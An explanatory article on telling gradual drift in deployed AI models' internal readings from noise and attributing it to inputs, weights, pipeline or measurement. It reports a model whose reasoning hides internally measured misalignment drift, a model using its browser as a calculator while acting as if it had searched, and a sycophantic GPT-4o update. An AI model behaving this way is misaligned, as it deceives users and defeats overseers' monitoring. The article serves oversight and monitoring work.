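# Finding the cause of gradual internal drift in deployed AI models

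## What is internal drift in a deployed model, and what can cause it?

Internal drift is a gradual, lasting change in measurements of a machine-learning model's internal computations while the model is in use. The model might score loan applications for a bank or answer questions in a chat product. Its operators keep measuring it after release, usually at fixed intervals, and can record intermediate values as well as outputs. When those intermediate values move slowly in one direction from month to month, something has probably changed, though not necessarily the model. People may be sending different requests, the software around the model may be handling requests differently, or somebody may have changed the measurement.

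### The quantities that drift

A neural network turns an input into an output by a long series of multiplications and additions. Its *weights* are the numbers it multiplies by, billions of them in a large language model. Training sets them, and afterwards they sit in a file. Its *activations* are the intermediate results, a fresh list of numbers at every layer of the network for every input. A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and its last step gives each token i in the vocabulary a raw score zᵢ. A function called softmax converts these scores into probabilities,

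pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

and the system normally draws the next token of its answer from them.

A single activation rarely means much to a human, so a *linear probe* combines thousands of them into one score for one property. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) builds probes for harmful requests from prompts such as "How can I kill a person?" and innocent prompts with the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" For each prompt, Tsatsos averages the activations after one chosen layer over the last eight tokens, which gives a vector x (4,096 numbers long in Llama-3.1-8B). An ordinary linear classifier then finds a direction w and an offset b that separate the two kinds of prompt, and the score of any new prompt is w · x + b. The score changes only when x moves along w, so activations can change a lot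 in directions perpendicular to w without affecting it.

Probe scores are one kind of *internal statistic*. Others are the average of an activation, the probability of a particular token, and how often a feature is active in a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that represents activations as a small number of active features. A periodic evaluation runs a set of inputs through the system, computes the statistic for each input and stores the average, which is called a *reading*.

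Reading a model's internal state takes more access than reading its answers, but there is some evidence that it can reveal changes the answers hide. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned (further trained) two small models on medical advice and varied how much of the advice was subtly harmful. In the model that reasons before it answers, internal readings moved steadily as the harmful share grew, but the answers did not change until the share passed three quarters. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the answers shifted in step with the internal readings. The result shows that answers can hide an internal change, but because these were deliberate changes to small open models, it does not show how often this happens in commercial products. Developers have begun to use probes in live service. *Building Production-Ready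 Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how probes went from a diagnostic technique to a safety monitor, and *Undercurrent* (2026) presents software for running them inside the engines that serve many users' requests at once.

### The layers of a deployed system

The weights are only one part of what a user interacts with. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model, a function learned from data, from the machine-learning system, which also includes the data sources, the serving software and machines, the application and the people who run it. For a chat assistant or coding agent, one can trace a request through that system and note what may change at each level.

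The first possible cause is a change in the **input data**, since users and their habits change. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that when OpenAI's engineers looked into complaints about their coding agent Codex, they found, among other things, that people were connecting more external tools to it over time, which made the typical set-up more complex.

The **system prompt** is the operator's standing instruction, which the software places before whatever the user types. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company added a line to its coding agent's prompt on 16 April 2026 asking for shorter replies. Broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, caused by the added line rather than by any change to the weights, and the company removed the line four days after adding it.

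**Retrieval** fetches documents and pastes them into the prompt, so rebuilding the search index changes the text the model processes even when users ask the same questions. **Routing** decides which model version or machine handles a request. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) points out that sending part of the traffic to another version during an experiment is enough to shift a system's predictions.

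The **weights** change when a developer retrains or fine-tunes the model, or stores the weights in fewer bits to save money. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a loop at the coding company Cursor that trains a model on users' reactions and can deploy a new version every five hours. On a monthly chart, such frequent small steps would be hard to distinguish from gradual change. The model's name can stay the same through these updates. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year of its launch, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) distinguishes a *snapshot*, which is one immutable version, from an *alias*, which is a name that the provider can point at a new version. The alias "deepseek-chat" has been available since May 2024 and has pointed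 to several models in that time. The paper calls changes that reach users without public notice *silent updates*.

The **serving software** is the layer below the weights. It groups requests into batches, runs the arithmetic and picks the tokens. A bug in how Codex restricted its choice of tokens made the agent switch languages mid-sentence. Tibo reported that this happened in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The **hardware** is the lowest layer. The Codex team ran its tests on each type of machine in the fleet, saw slightly worse results on some older machines and retired them.

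An engineer who watches only the model's output sees the combined effect of all these layers. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 academic and industry sources on monitoring and found none that covered an entire production system. This lack of coverage limits how far anyone can trace a fault from one layer to another.

### A reading as a function of four things

For the purpose of finding a cause, the layers reduce to three sources of change, and the measurement adds a fourth. Let D stand for the inputs and W for the weights. Let P stand for the *pipeline*, meaning everything apart from the weights that turns a request into an output: data processing, prompts, retrieval, routing, serving software and hardware. Let E stand for the *instrument*, which comprises the test set, the probe or feature dictionary, any AI judge and the evaluation code. A reading R is then

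R = f(D, W, P, E) + noise.

In a hypothetical example, a company runs a support assistant on a language model. Each month, its engineers sample that month's requests, apply a linear probe for harmful requests and record the mean score.

| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe score | 0.200 | 0.212 | 0.231 | 0.248 | 0.268 | 0.290 |

Each figure has a standard error of 0.010, which is the typical distance between a sample's mean and the mean over all that month's requests. The figure rose by 0.090 between January and June.

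With a linear probe, the function f is R = w · x̄ + b, where x̄ is the average activation vector over the month's sample, because the mean of the scores equals the score of the mean activation. Inputs, weights and pipeline can affect the reading only by changing x̄. The instrument supplies w and b, and a new w or b can change the reading even if every activation is the same as in January. If the engineers had used a *fixed probe set*, a stored list of inputs that they run unchanged at every evaluation, D would be constant by design, and an edit to the list would count as a change in E.

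Weights do not wear out. Answering a request uses them without altering them, and a file that nobody replaces holds the same numbers in June as in January. Some variation remains even so. A new sample of requests gives a slightly different mean, and the arithmetic itself is not perfectly repeatable, because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on the order of addition, which changes with the number of requests in a batch. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 again and again for two weeks and saw the log probabilities of the first token fluctuate around their averages. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, looked inside three open models and found that a change of batch size alone, in a common 16-bit number format, displaced activations by about 1%. The displacement had no consistent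 direction, and when Khatri compared runs on identical prompts, across batch sizes and number formats, only 0.076% of probe verdicts differed. Jitter of that kind widens the scatter of readings. It does not by itself push them uphill for half a year. (Activations taken while the model writes its answer are less steady, since a rounding difference can tip the choice of a word and so change the text that follows.)

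If a rise is too large and sustained to be noise, at least one of D, W, P and E has changed. A flat line doesn't show that all four stayed the same, because two changes can cancel out. A change in one can also affect another. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fitted to a model fell to near chance after the model was trained for 1,500 more steps. The change in W had ruined E, even though the probes themselves were unchanged.

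### Kinds of change in the inputs

Statisticians have older names for shifts in data, defined by which probability distribution changes. Here, X is an input and Y is the outcome the model should predict. The examples come from *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026).

- *Covariate shift* is a change in the inputs, P(X), while the relation of outcome to input, P(Y|X), stays the same, as when a model trained on younger patients begins to receive older ones.
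- *Prevalence shift*, or label shift, is a change in how common the outcomes are, P(Y), while each outcome looks the same in the data, P(X|Y), as when disease rates differ between two hospitals but the symptoms do not.
- *Concept shift* is a change in P(Y|X) while the inputs stay the same, as when a revised treatment protocol alters what happens to patients with the same features.

These shifts affect internal readings to different degrees. In the support assistant, a prevalence shift would mean that a larger share of requests is harmful. If harmful requests score 0.9 higher on average than harmless ones, a rise of ten percentage points in their share would produce the whole 0.090 rise. A pure concept shift would not change the readings, since activations depend on the input and the input has not changed. The model could therefore become badly wrong about the world without any change in its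 internal statistics.

The three names also don't indicate why a distribution changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Suppose recorded listening falls. People may really be listening less, which is a *population change* and means that more of them will cancel. Or a failed database join may have filled the activity field with zeros even though people are listening as much as before, which is a *materialization change*. By the definitions above, the second change belongs to P because data processing caused it, but an engineer who inspects only the inputs that reached the model will mistake it for a change in D.

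### Why the cause matters

Different causes call for different repairs, and a wrong diagnosis can be worse than none. Leest and colleagues tested this on the subscriber data. They used a standard correction called importance weighting, which assumes that the population has changed and gives more weight to the kinds of customer that have become common. Where that assumption was true, the method's estimate of the model's F1-score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) was off by 0.01, compared with 0.12 for assuming that performance had not changed. Where the real cause was a broken join that zeroed the activity of half the customers, the estimate was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) warn in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that recalibrating a model for a new disease rate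 may drastically degrade its calibration if the images are what changed.

The same alert can have different causes, and some need no repair. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical alert about falling page visits from younger shoppers. If a marketing campaign aimed at older people explains the drop, the engineer can wait. If a rival's sale has changed how young people shop, the model needs retraining, and if the cause is a silent change in the data format, the engineer needs to repair the pipeline.

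The support assistant's rise from 0.200 to 0.290 is just as ambiguous.

| What might have happened since January | Source | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| More users send harmful requests | D | Check that the model still copes; retrain or recalibrate if it does not |
| A preprocessing fault cuts off the start of long messages, so alarming sentences lose their context | P | Repair the fault |
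| An engineer rewrites the system prompt | P | Test the new prompt and restore the old one if it does harm |
| The developer fine-tunes the model, with an unwanted side effect | W | Roll back to the earlier weights |
| A colleague refits the probe on new examples | E | Correct the measurement and leave the model alone |

After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users, OpenAI first changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version. If the cause were a colleague refitting the probe, the same effort would bring back an older model and leave the reading at 0.290. Retraining would also be a poor fix for the preprocessing fault, because the new model would learn from the damaged messages.

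## How is slow drift told apart from noise?

Before looking for a cause, the support assistant's engineers need to know, preferably long before June, that the score really rose. Two monthly readings differ even when the system hasn't changed, because each month brings a different sample of requests. With a standard error of 0.010 on each reading, the difference between two readings has a standard error of √(0.010² + 0.010²) = 0.014. If the system hasn't changed, that difference stays within 1.96 standard errors, or 0.028, in 95% of cases. If the engineers set their alarm threshold at 0.028, the result depends on what they compare each month's reading with.

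| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe score | 0.200 | 0.212 | 0.231 | 0.248 | 0.268 | 0.290 |
| Change from previous month | – | 0.012 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.022 |
| Change from January | – | 0.012 | 0.031 | 0.048 | 0.068 | 0.090 |

Comparing each month with the previous one never raises an alarm, because no monthly step exceeds 0.028, even though the total rise is more than three times the threshold. Comparing each month with January raises an alarm in March.

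### Fixed and rolling baselines

January is a *fixed baseline*, while the previous month is the shortest possible *rolling baseline*, one that moves forward with each new reading. Longer rolling baselines have the same weakness in a milder form. If the true score rises by b every month, the expected gap between a new reading and the mean of the previous w readings is b(w + 1)/2, however long the rise continues. The assistant's score rises by about 0.018 a month, so a three-month window gives a gap of 0.036, which is enough for an alarm. A rise of 0.005 a month would give a gap of 0.010, well below the 0.023 needed for an alarm. That drift could continue for years without being detected, whereas the distance from January would be expected to pass 0.028 in the sixth month.

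*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) proves a similar result for a sudden, lasting shift, assuming independent readings. Once the window contains only readings from after the shift, the chance of an alarm falls to the ordinary false-alarm rate. A more sensitive statistic cannot fix this, because the baseline has moved.

Fixed baselines have a drawback too, because they can raise alarms about harmless changes. In a simulation by Helm and colleagues, language-model agents exchanged answers to questions, some of whose correct answers changed over time. A fixed baseline raised repeated alarms while the agents were only learning, and a rolling one mostly stayed within its limits. The fixed baseline still seems the better choice for attributing drift, because a rolling baseline can absorb the drift, and then nobody looks for the cause. Engineers may spend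 some time on an alarm about a harmless change, but once they have explained it they can set a new baseline and note the date.

### Adding up small deviations

A comparison with January uses only the latest reading and ignores the months between. The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, accumulates them. Its one-sided form, for detecting a rise, is

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k),

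where z(t) is the distance of the reading from the baseline in standard errors. The allowance k is subtracted at every step, so that ordinary scatter does not build up, and the maximum stops the sum from falling below zero. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* advises setting k to half the shift one wants to detect. With k = 0.5 the engineers are looking for a lasting shift of one standard error, or 0.010.

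Suppose they treat the baseline of 0.200 as known, start from zero and choose an alarm threshold of 4.

| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z(t) | 0 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| S(t) | 0 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 7.6 |

The CUSUM raises its alarm in April, a month later than the plain comparison, but it gives far fewer false alarms. Against a known baseline, a 95% threshold gives a false upward alarm about once in 40 readings, and this CUSUM gives one about once in 340. The assistant's score climbs so quickly that a single reading soon stands out, so a CUSUM has less of an advantage here than it does for small shifts that stay small. The chapter's figures show this by comparing the average number of readings before an alarm for a two-sided CUSUM (k = 0.5, threshold 5) and for a chart that reacts only to single readings more than three standard errors from a known baseline.

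| Lasting shift, in standard errors | Single-reading chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

A team that measures monthly would need almost four years to collect 44 readings. Even the CUSUM would need ten months, which is a good reason to measure more often. The CUSUM also gives a rough start date for the drift. The assistant's sum was last at zero in January, so the engineers should look first at changes made soon after that.

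January's 0.200 is only an estimate of the baseline, with a standard error of 0.010, and its error enters every later z. If the true score in January was 0.210, an unchanged system would add about 0.5 to the sum each month and raise a false alarm after eight or nine months. The engineers can allow for this uncertainty by dividing by 0.014 instead of 0.010. The sums then become 0.3, 2.0 and 4.9, and the alarm still comes in April. But this only slows the false accumulation, because an error common to every comparison does not average out. It is better to take several baseline readings before monitoring begins. Averaging four readings halves the baseline's standard error to 0.005.

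### Repeated looks and many statistics

A 95% threshold limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% for a single comparison. If a team makes twelve independent comparisons in a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. Comparisons that share a January baseline are not independent, so the chance is lower for them, but still well above 5%. Tracking many statistics also increases false alarms. A team that tracks 1,000 features of a sparse autoencoder should expect 50 false alarms a month.

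The Bonferroni correction, the simplest adjustment for testing many statistics, divides the permitted error rate by the number of statistics tested. For 1,000 features, it raises the threshold for a difference between two readings from 0.028 to 0.057. If the assistant's probe score were one of those features, the comparison with January would trigger an alarm in May instead of March.

Some tests are designed for repeated checks with no fixed end. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) calls a test *anytime valid* if its false-alarm probability is at most α no matter when testing stops. Such a test works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that the mean reading has not risen. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and picks a stake λ before each new value x arrives. The wealth is then multiplied by 1 + λ(x − m), where m is the highest mean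 that still counts as no rise. If the mean has not risen, this factor is at most 1 on average, so no betting strategy is profitable on average, and the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. Engineers can therefore check after every reading and raise an alarm as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α.

In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied such a test to 137,154 posts from an online forum about ChatGPT. They trained sparse autoencoders on numerical representations of the posts and followed selected features day by day. Each feature's baseline was its average up to the start of the test, and a rise counted only if it took the feature more than 5% above that baseline. They set α at 0.1, so the wealth had to reach 10, and used the Bonferroni correction when they followed several features.

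One feature captured posts about relying on ChatGPT as a therapist or confidant. A test of this feature, started at GPT-4o's release on 13 May 2024, would have raised an alert on 20 October 2024 if the feature were the only one followed, on 29 October if it were one of three, and on 16 December if it were one of 64. GPT-4o's behaviour was not widely debated in public until April 2025. The analysis was retrospective, however, and the researchers picked the therapy feature by hand. The choice of features affected the result more than the correction for testing several at once. When the features were learned from the first 16 weeks of posts, the therapy test never raised an alert, even when it ran alone.

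The protection requires more data. Suppose the assistant's readings lie between 0 and 1 and the engineers allow the same 5% tolerance, which puts m at 0.210. If they bet the largest stake that Dai and colleagues permit, λ = 1, on each reading from February to June, their wealth would reach 1.21, far below 10. The test does not use the small standard error and assumes only that values stay between 0 and 1. It suits a stream of daily or individual values much better than six monthly averages.

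Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, developed a relative of this test for cases where nobody knows in advance what will change. Their method starts a new bet at every observation, so losses from a long quiet period do not delay the detection of a later change. It adds up the wealth of all these bets and raises an alarm when the total M reaches 1/α:

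M(t) = (1 + M(t−1)) · (1 + λ(t) · r(t)).

Here r(t) is the new observation's score minus the average score over a stored calibration set. A classifier is repeatedly retrained on past data to learn which score best separates old observations from new ones. Unlike the forum study's guarantee, this one makes the *average* time to a false alarm at least 1/α observations, so a false alarm will come eventually. The guarantee is exact only in the limit of an infinitely large calibration set, but 30 calibration samples were enough in the experiments.

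Zhou and colleagues tested monitors on draft clinical notes from an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco, using the 60 days on either side of a known model update. Monitors that learned what to look for detected the update faster than monitors with a fixed score. A version that phrased its scores as yes-or-no questions also indicated that doctors restructured the drafts less often and removed less redundant text after the update. The researchers warn that such a description may only be correlated with the real cause.

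Drift is also harder to tell from noise when observations depend on one another. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, points out that users adapt to a system's earlier answers, so successive interactions are not independent. The forum study's test is still valid as long as the expected next value, given everything before it, is no higher than m, but Zhou and colleagues' method and the CUSUM figures above both assume independent observations.

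### Measuring the noise

Every calculation so far has used the standard error of 0.010. If that figure covers only the sampling of requests, and the software or the probe also adds noise, all the thresholds are too low. Kaplan measured the noise directly in an October 2026 study that compared models fine-tuned on medical advice. The main quantity was the share of answers that an AI judge classed as aligned, which is a behavioural measure, but the same steps apply to an internal statistic.

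The two models were Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no reasoning phase. Kaplan wrote 30 questions on self-interest (whether the model would decline resources or influence that its task doesn't need) and 30 on accepting human oversight, each in six wordings. Another 35 questions were harmful requests from a public benchmark.

In a null test, every version of a model answered every question twice. The true difference between a version's two sets of answers is zero, so any difference that appears is noise. On self-interest, it was typically about 3 percentage points. The 95% intervals excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, as expected by chance. The support assistant's engineers could do the same by drawing two separate samples from January's requests and running both through the January system.

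A method that correctly reports no drift when nothing has changed might still miss real drift, so Kaplan tested it on changes of known size. The harmful share of the 6,000 training answers rose from none to all, in eleven steps for Qwen and four for Llama. Kaplan used the version trained only on correct answers as the reference, to separate the effect of harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself. This was necessary because fine-tuning on correct answers alone lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points.

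When the judge scored 600 answers a second time, it gave 98.5% of them the same label. In the self-interest comparisons, the judge accounted for 2 to 16% of the variability and the models' own randomness for 73 to 96%. Asking more questions would therefore improve precision, but a better judge would hardly help. A judge that changes between evaluations is a different problem. Kaplan also found that answers to different wordings of a question tend to agree, which multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. Similarly, the assistant's standard error could be too small if a few heavy users send many of the requests.

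Kaplan defines the **smallest detectable shift** as the shift that a test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors of the difference. On self-interest, it was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, 6.5 to 8 with reasoning off, and 8 to 11 for Llama. For the harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving it takes four times as many questions. The difference between two of the assistant's monthly readings has a standard error of 0.014, so the smallest detectable shift is 2.8 × 0.014 = 0.040. This is higher than the alarm threshold of 0.028 because a true shift exactly at the threshold triggers the alarm only half the time.

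When a comparison detects no change, Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains the comparison's 90% interval. The assistant's difference in February was 0.012, with a 90% interval from −0.011 to 0.035. The lack of an alarm that month therefore means that any change was probably smaller than 0.035, but a rise of that size would still be more than a third of the whole drift.

These checks support the study's main finding, a change in Qwen's activations that was not visible in its reasoning. Kaplan measured the activations with published trait-monitoring code, which calculates how far they move along directions associated with traits such as power-seeking.

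| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in aligned self-interest answers, reasoning on (points) | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| The same, reasoning off (points) | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Internal power-seeking reading (share of its full shift) | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

At a 75% harmful share, answers given with reasoning on were within 2.9 points of the reference, by the bound just described. The same weights answered 30 points worse with reasoning off. In a separate run, just 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the drift, reducing the visible drift from 21 points to 5. Meaningless filler text of the same length seemed to hide some of it too, though Kaplan regards that result as exploratory. Llama's answers and internal readings moved together.

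Correct advice alone shifted Qwen's internal reading for power-seeking about twice as much as harmful advice added on top of it, yet the model's answers on self-interest got no worse. A shift along a "power-seeking" direction is therefore evidence that the model has changed, but not that it seeks power. Two training runs on the same data with different random seeds differed by 16% of the full shift on this trait, so the 20% reading in the table is barely larger than the noise. Resampling the test prompts moved the readings by only 1 to 3%, so an error bar based on prompts alone would badly understate the uncertainty about a retraining run's effect.

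Kaplan lists other limits besides the small open models and the deliberately induced drift. The study covers three of the eight dispositions originally planned, and most doses were tested with only one training run. Kaplan did not test closed models, updates by providers or a model that conceals drift on purpose. With reasoning on, Qwen gave the aligned self-interest answer about 95% of the time, which left almost no room to measure an improvement. Kaplan also discarded answers that ran out of tokens, and later tests suggest that this hid some of the drift. Readings of the unmodified Qwen varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, as much as the smallest shift the method could detect.

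## How can replaying stored inputs separate the causes?

By June the support assistant's engineers know that the score has risen, but not why. If the company kept January's requests, weights, pipeline and instrument, the engineers can run a *crossed replay*, which combines January's parts with June's to see which combinations raise the score.

### Crossing old and new versions

1. Run January's requests through January's weights and pipeline, and score the activations with January's probe. The result should match the stored reading of 0.200.
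2. Go back to that starting point each time and replace one part with its June version: the requests, then the weights, then the pipeline.
3. Replace the parts two at a time, and finally all three.
4. Score the activations from the last run again with June's probe. The result should match June's reading of 0.290.

| Requests (D) | Weights (W) | Pipeline (P) | Mean score, January probe |
|---|---|---|---|
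| January | January | January | 0.200 |
| June | January | January | 0.230 |
| January | June | January | 0.220 |
| January | January | June | 0.205 |
| June | June | January | 0.270 |
| June | January | June | 0.235 |
| January | June | June | 0.225 |
| June | June | June | 0.275 |

The score is 0.275 when everything except the probe is updated. June's probe gives 0.290 on the same stored activations, so 0.015 of the 0.090 rise comes from the change of probe. The other 0.075 comes from changes in the requests, the weights and the pipeline.

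The 0.015 figure holds only for June's activations. Replacing a linear probe (w, b) with (w′, b′) changes the average reading by (w′ − w) · x̄ + (b′ − b), which depends on the average activation x̄ unless the direction w stayed the same. The engineers can check this by scoring all eight sets of activations with both probes, without running the model again.

Step 1 is a null test of the replay itself. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe a replay at OpenAI that needed such a test. They took stored ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a different model write the next reply. They then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, so they measured outputs rather than activations. They used conversations from the time of GPT-5.2 to forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave. The worst forecast was for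 "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2.

To find the source of such errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment, so the only difference was that the replay software replaced the live service. This difference accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. If the researchers had skipped this comparison, they might have attributed the errors to the older conversations.

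Replay also reduces noise. When the engineers compare two sets of weights, they run the same requests through both, so the random variation from sampling requests largely cancels. If the *change* in a request's score varies a tenth as much as the scores themselves, the standard error of the comparison falls from 0.014 to 0.001, and a pipeline effect of 0.005 becomes measurable. Comparing January's requests with June's still involves two different samples, so the estimated effect of the change in requests keeps a standard error of about 0.014.

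### What a fixed probe set misses

A team that runs a fixed probe set every month already produces the rows of this table that use January's requests. In June, January's probe would read 0.225 on that set, a rise of 0.025 that new user behaviour cannot explain.

The new weights raise the score by 0.020 on January's requests and by 0.040 on June's, but a fixed set of January requests shows only the smaller effect. A fixed set can also miss an effect completely. Suppose the company introduces image uploads in March and a later fine-tune changes how the model processes images. The score on a probe set of text messages from January would stay the same, however large that change was.

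Williams and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost with old inputs by replaying WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The replay worked in part, though OpenAI had seen little reason to expect it to, since people's uses of chatbots had shifted and old conversations might not provoke the failures that current ones do. Predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, against 1.75 for recent private conversations, and the replay correctly identified the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time. Old inputs can therefore give a rough estimate of a newer model's behavior, at least in ordinary chat. Williams and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence of robustness when a model gains new abilities to act.

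A stored input also has to be complete. A chat model responds to the whole conversation so far, and *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) concludes that replaying only the last message measures a different task. Compressed versions of the earlier conversation recovered most of the average difference in satisfaction, but 30.8% of the time the model still behaved differently than it did with the full conversation.

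### Dividing the rise between the causes

How much of the 0.075 the engineers attribute to the new requests depends on which change they make first. If they change the requests first, the score rises by 0.030, and the new weights then add 0.040. If they change the weights first, the weights add only 0.020, and the requests then add 0.050. Both calculations are correct and use the same table. They differ because the requests and weights interact. Changed separately, they add 0.030 and 0.020, but changed together they add 0.070. The new weights might, for instance, react more strongly to the kind of request that has become common.

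The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a group of players, averages a factor's contribution over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here n is the number of factors, S runs over every set of factors that excludes i, and v(S) is the reading when the factors in S are new and the rest are old. For the requests, this gives

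φ_D = ⅓(0.230 − 0.200) + ⅙(0.270 − 0.220) + ⅙(0.235 − 0.205) + ⅓(0.275 − 0.225) = 0.040.

| | Requests changed first | Weights changed first | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 0.030 | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| Weights | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| Pipeline | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Instrument, changed last | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Total | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) applies Shapley values to changes in a model's data and proves two properties that are useful here. The shares add up to the total change, and a factor that did not change gets zero. The drawback is that each additional factor doubles the number of readings. Three factors need eight readings and ten need 1,024, so with many factors it is more practical to estimate the shares from a random sample of the orders in which the factors can be changed.

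Averaging also hides the interaction. If the engineers restore January's weights in the support assistant and leave everything else as it is in June, the score falls by 0.040, from 0.275 to 0.235. A system in which new requests always added 0.040 and new weights always added 0.030 would have the same Shapley values, but the same repair would lower its score by only 0.030.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives a starker case from failures of AI agents, which work through a task in many steps. If a failure happens only when two steps both go wrong, the Shapley value splits the blame equally between them. In a simulation with a known answer, the two steps received 0.44 and 0.45. Repairing either step would prevent the failure entirely, but the shares don't show this, so the engineers should report the interaction next to them. For requests and weights, the interaction is 0.270 − 0.230 −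 0.220 + 0.200 = 0.020.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026) object to averaging over orders at all. They study changes in Amazon's sales figures, where price affects the number of units sold but not the reverse. They argue that Shapley values in such cases include orders that could not have happened, so they change the causes in causal order instead. In their simulations, the two methods agreed when only one cause had changed, and the ordered method came closer to the true shares when both had. However, the "true" shares already assume the causal order, so the simulations cannot show that an ordered division is the right choice.

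For the support assistant, the choice depends on its history. If the developer fine-tuned the model on the new requests, the requests came first, and attributing 0.030 to the requests and 0.040 to the weights has a clear meaning. If the two changes were unrelated, there is no reason to prefer either order, and the Shapley value is a reasonable convention, though it is not a measurement like the eight readings.

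### Staged rollouts

Crossed replay compares two dates, but a gradual curve between them does not mean that the cause was gradual. Companies often release a new version to a small part of their traffic and then increase the share. If requests average 0.20 on the old version and 0.25 on the new one, and a fraction q of traffic has moved, the overall reading is

R = (1 − q) · 0.20 + q · 0.25.

| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun |
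|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic on the new version | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Overall reading | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

One abrupt change has produced a straight line. Engineers can see this by recording which version handled each request and plotting the versions separately, which here gives two flat lines. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives a similar example from ordinary web software. A faulty version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of traffic, so the overall error rate is 1% and the fault is barely visible until the engineers separate the errors by version.

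Several rollouts can overlap. Anthropic found that three changes to its coding agent, made on different schedules and each affecting a different slice of traffic, had together looked like a broad and inconsistent decline.

### Comparing versions on live traffic

During a rollout, the engineers can compare servers with and without the update. Google calls the updated part the *canary* and the rest the control. If the system assigns requests at random, both groups receive the same mix in the same week, so a change in users' behaviour affects both equally. *Canary analysis* (2018) describes a Google service that automates the comparison. The service tests only whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control, not whether either is healthy in absolute terms. This comparison helps with attribution because a gap between the groups points to the update, while a change in both points to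 the requests, the instrument or some common part of the pipeline.

However, the groups must differ only in the update. Google warns that the canary and the control may run on different machines, which can itself make their results differ. It also strongly advises running one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can contaminate each other's signals.

Comparing the whole service before and after an update is riskier, since everything else may change too. In the ChatGPT data, the rates of most kinds of misbehaviour varied more within a single model's lifetime than between successive models, although the largest changes came with new models. System-prompt updates contributed to the variation within a model's lifetime, so users cannot account for all of it. In *CARE* (2026), a report on customer-service agents, changes to the software around the model overlapped with model updates,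 so the trend across versions cannot be attributed to the model alone. Comparisons with the existing system in the same period remain valid.

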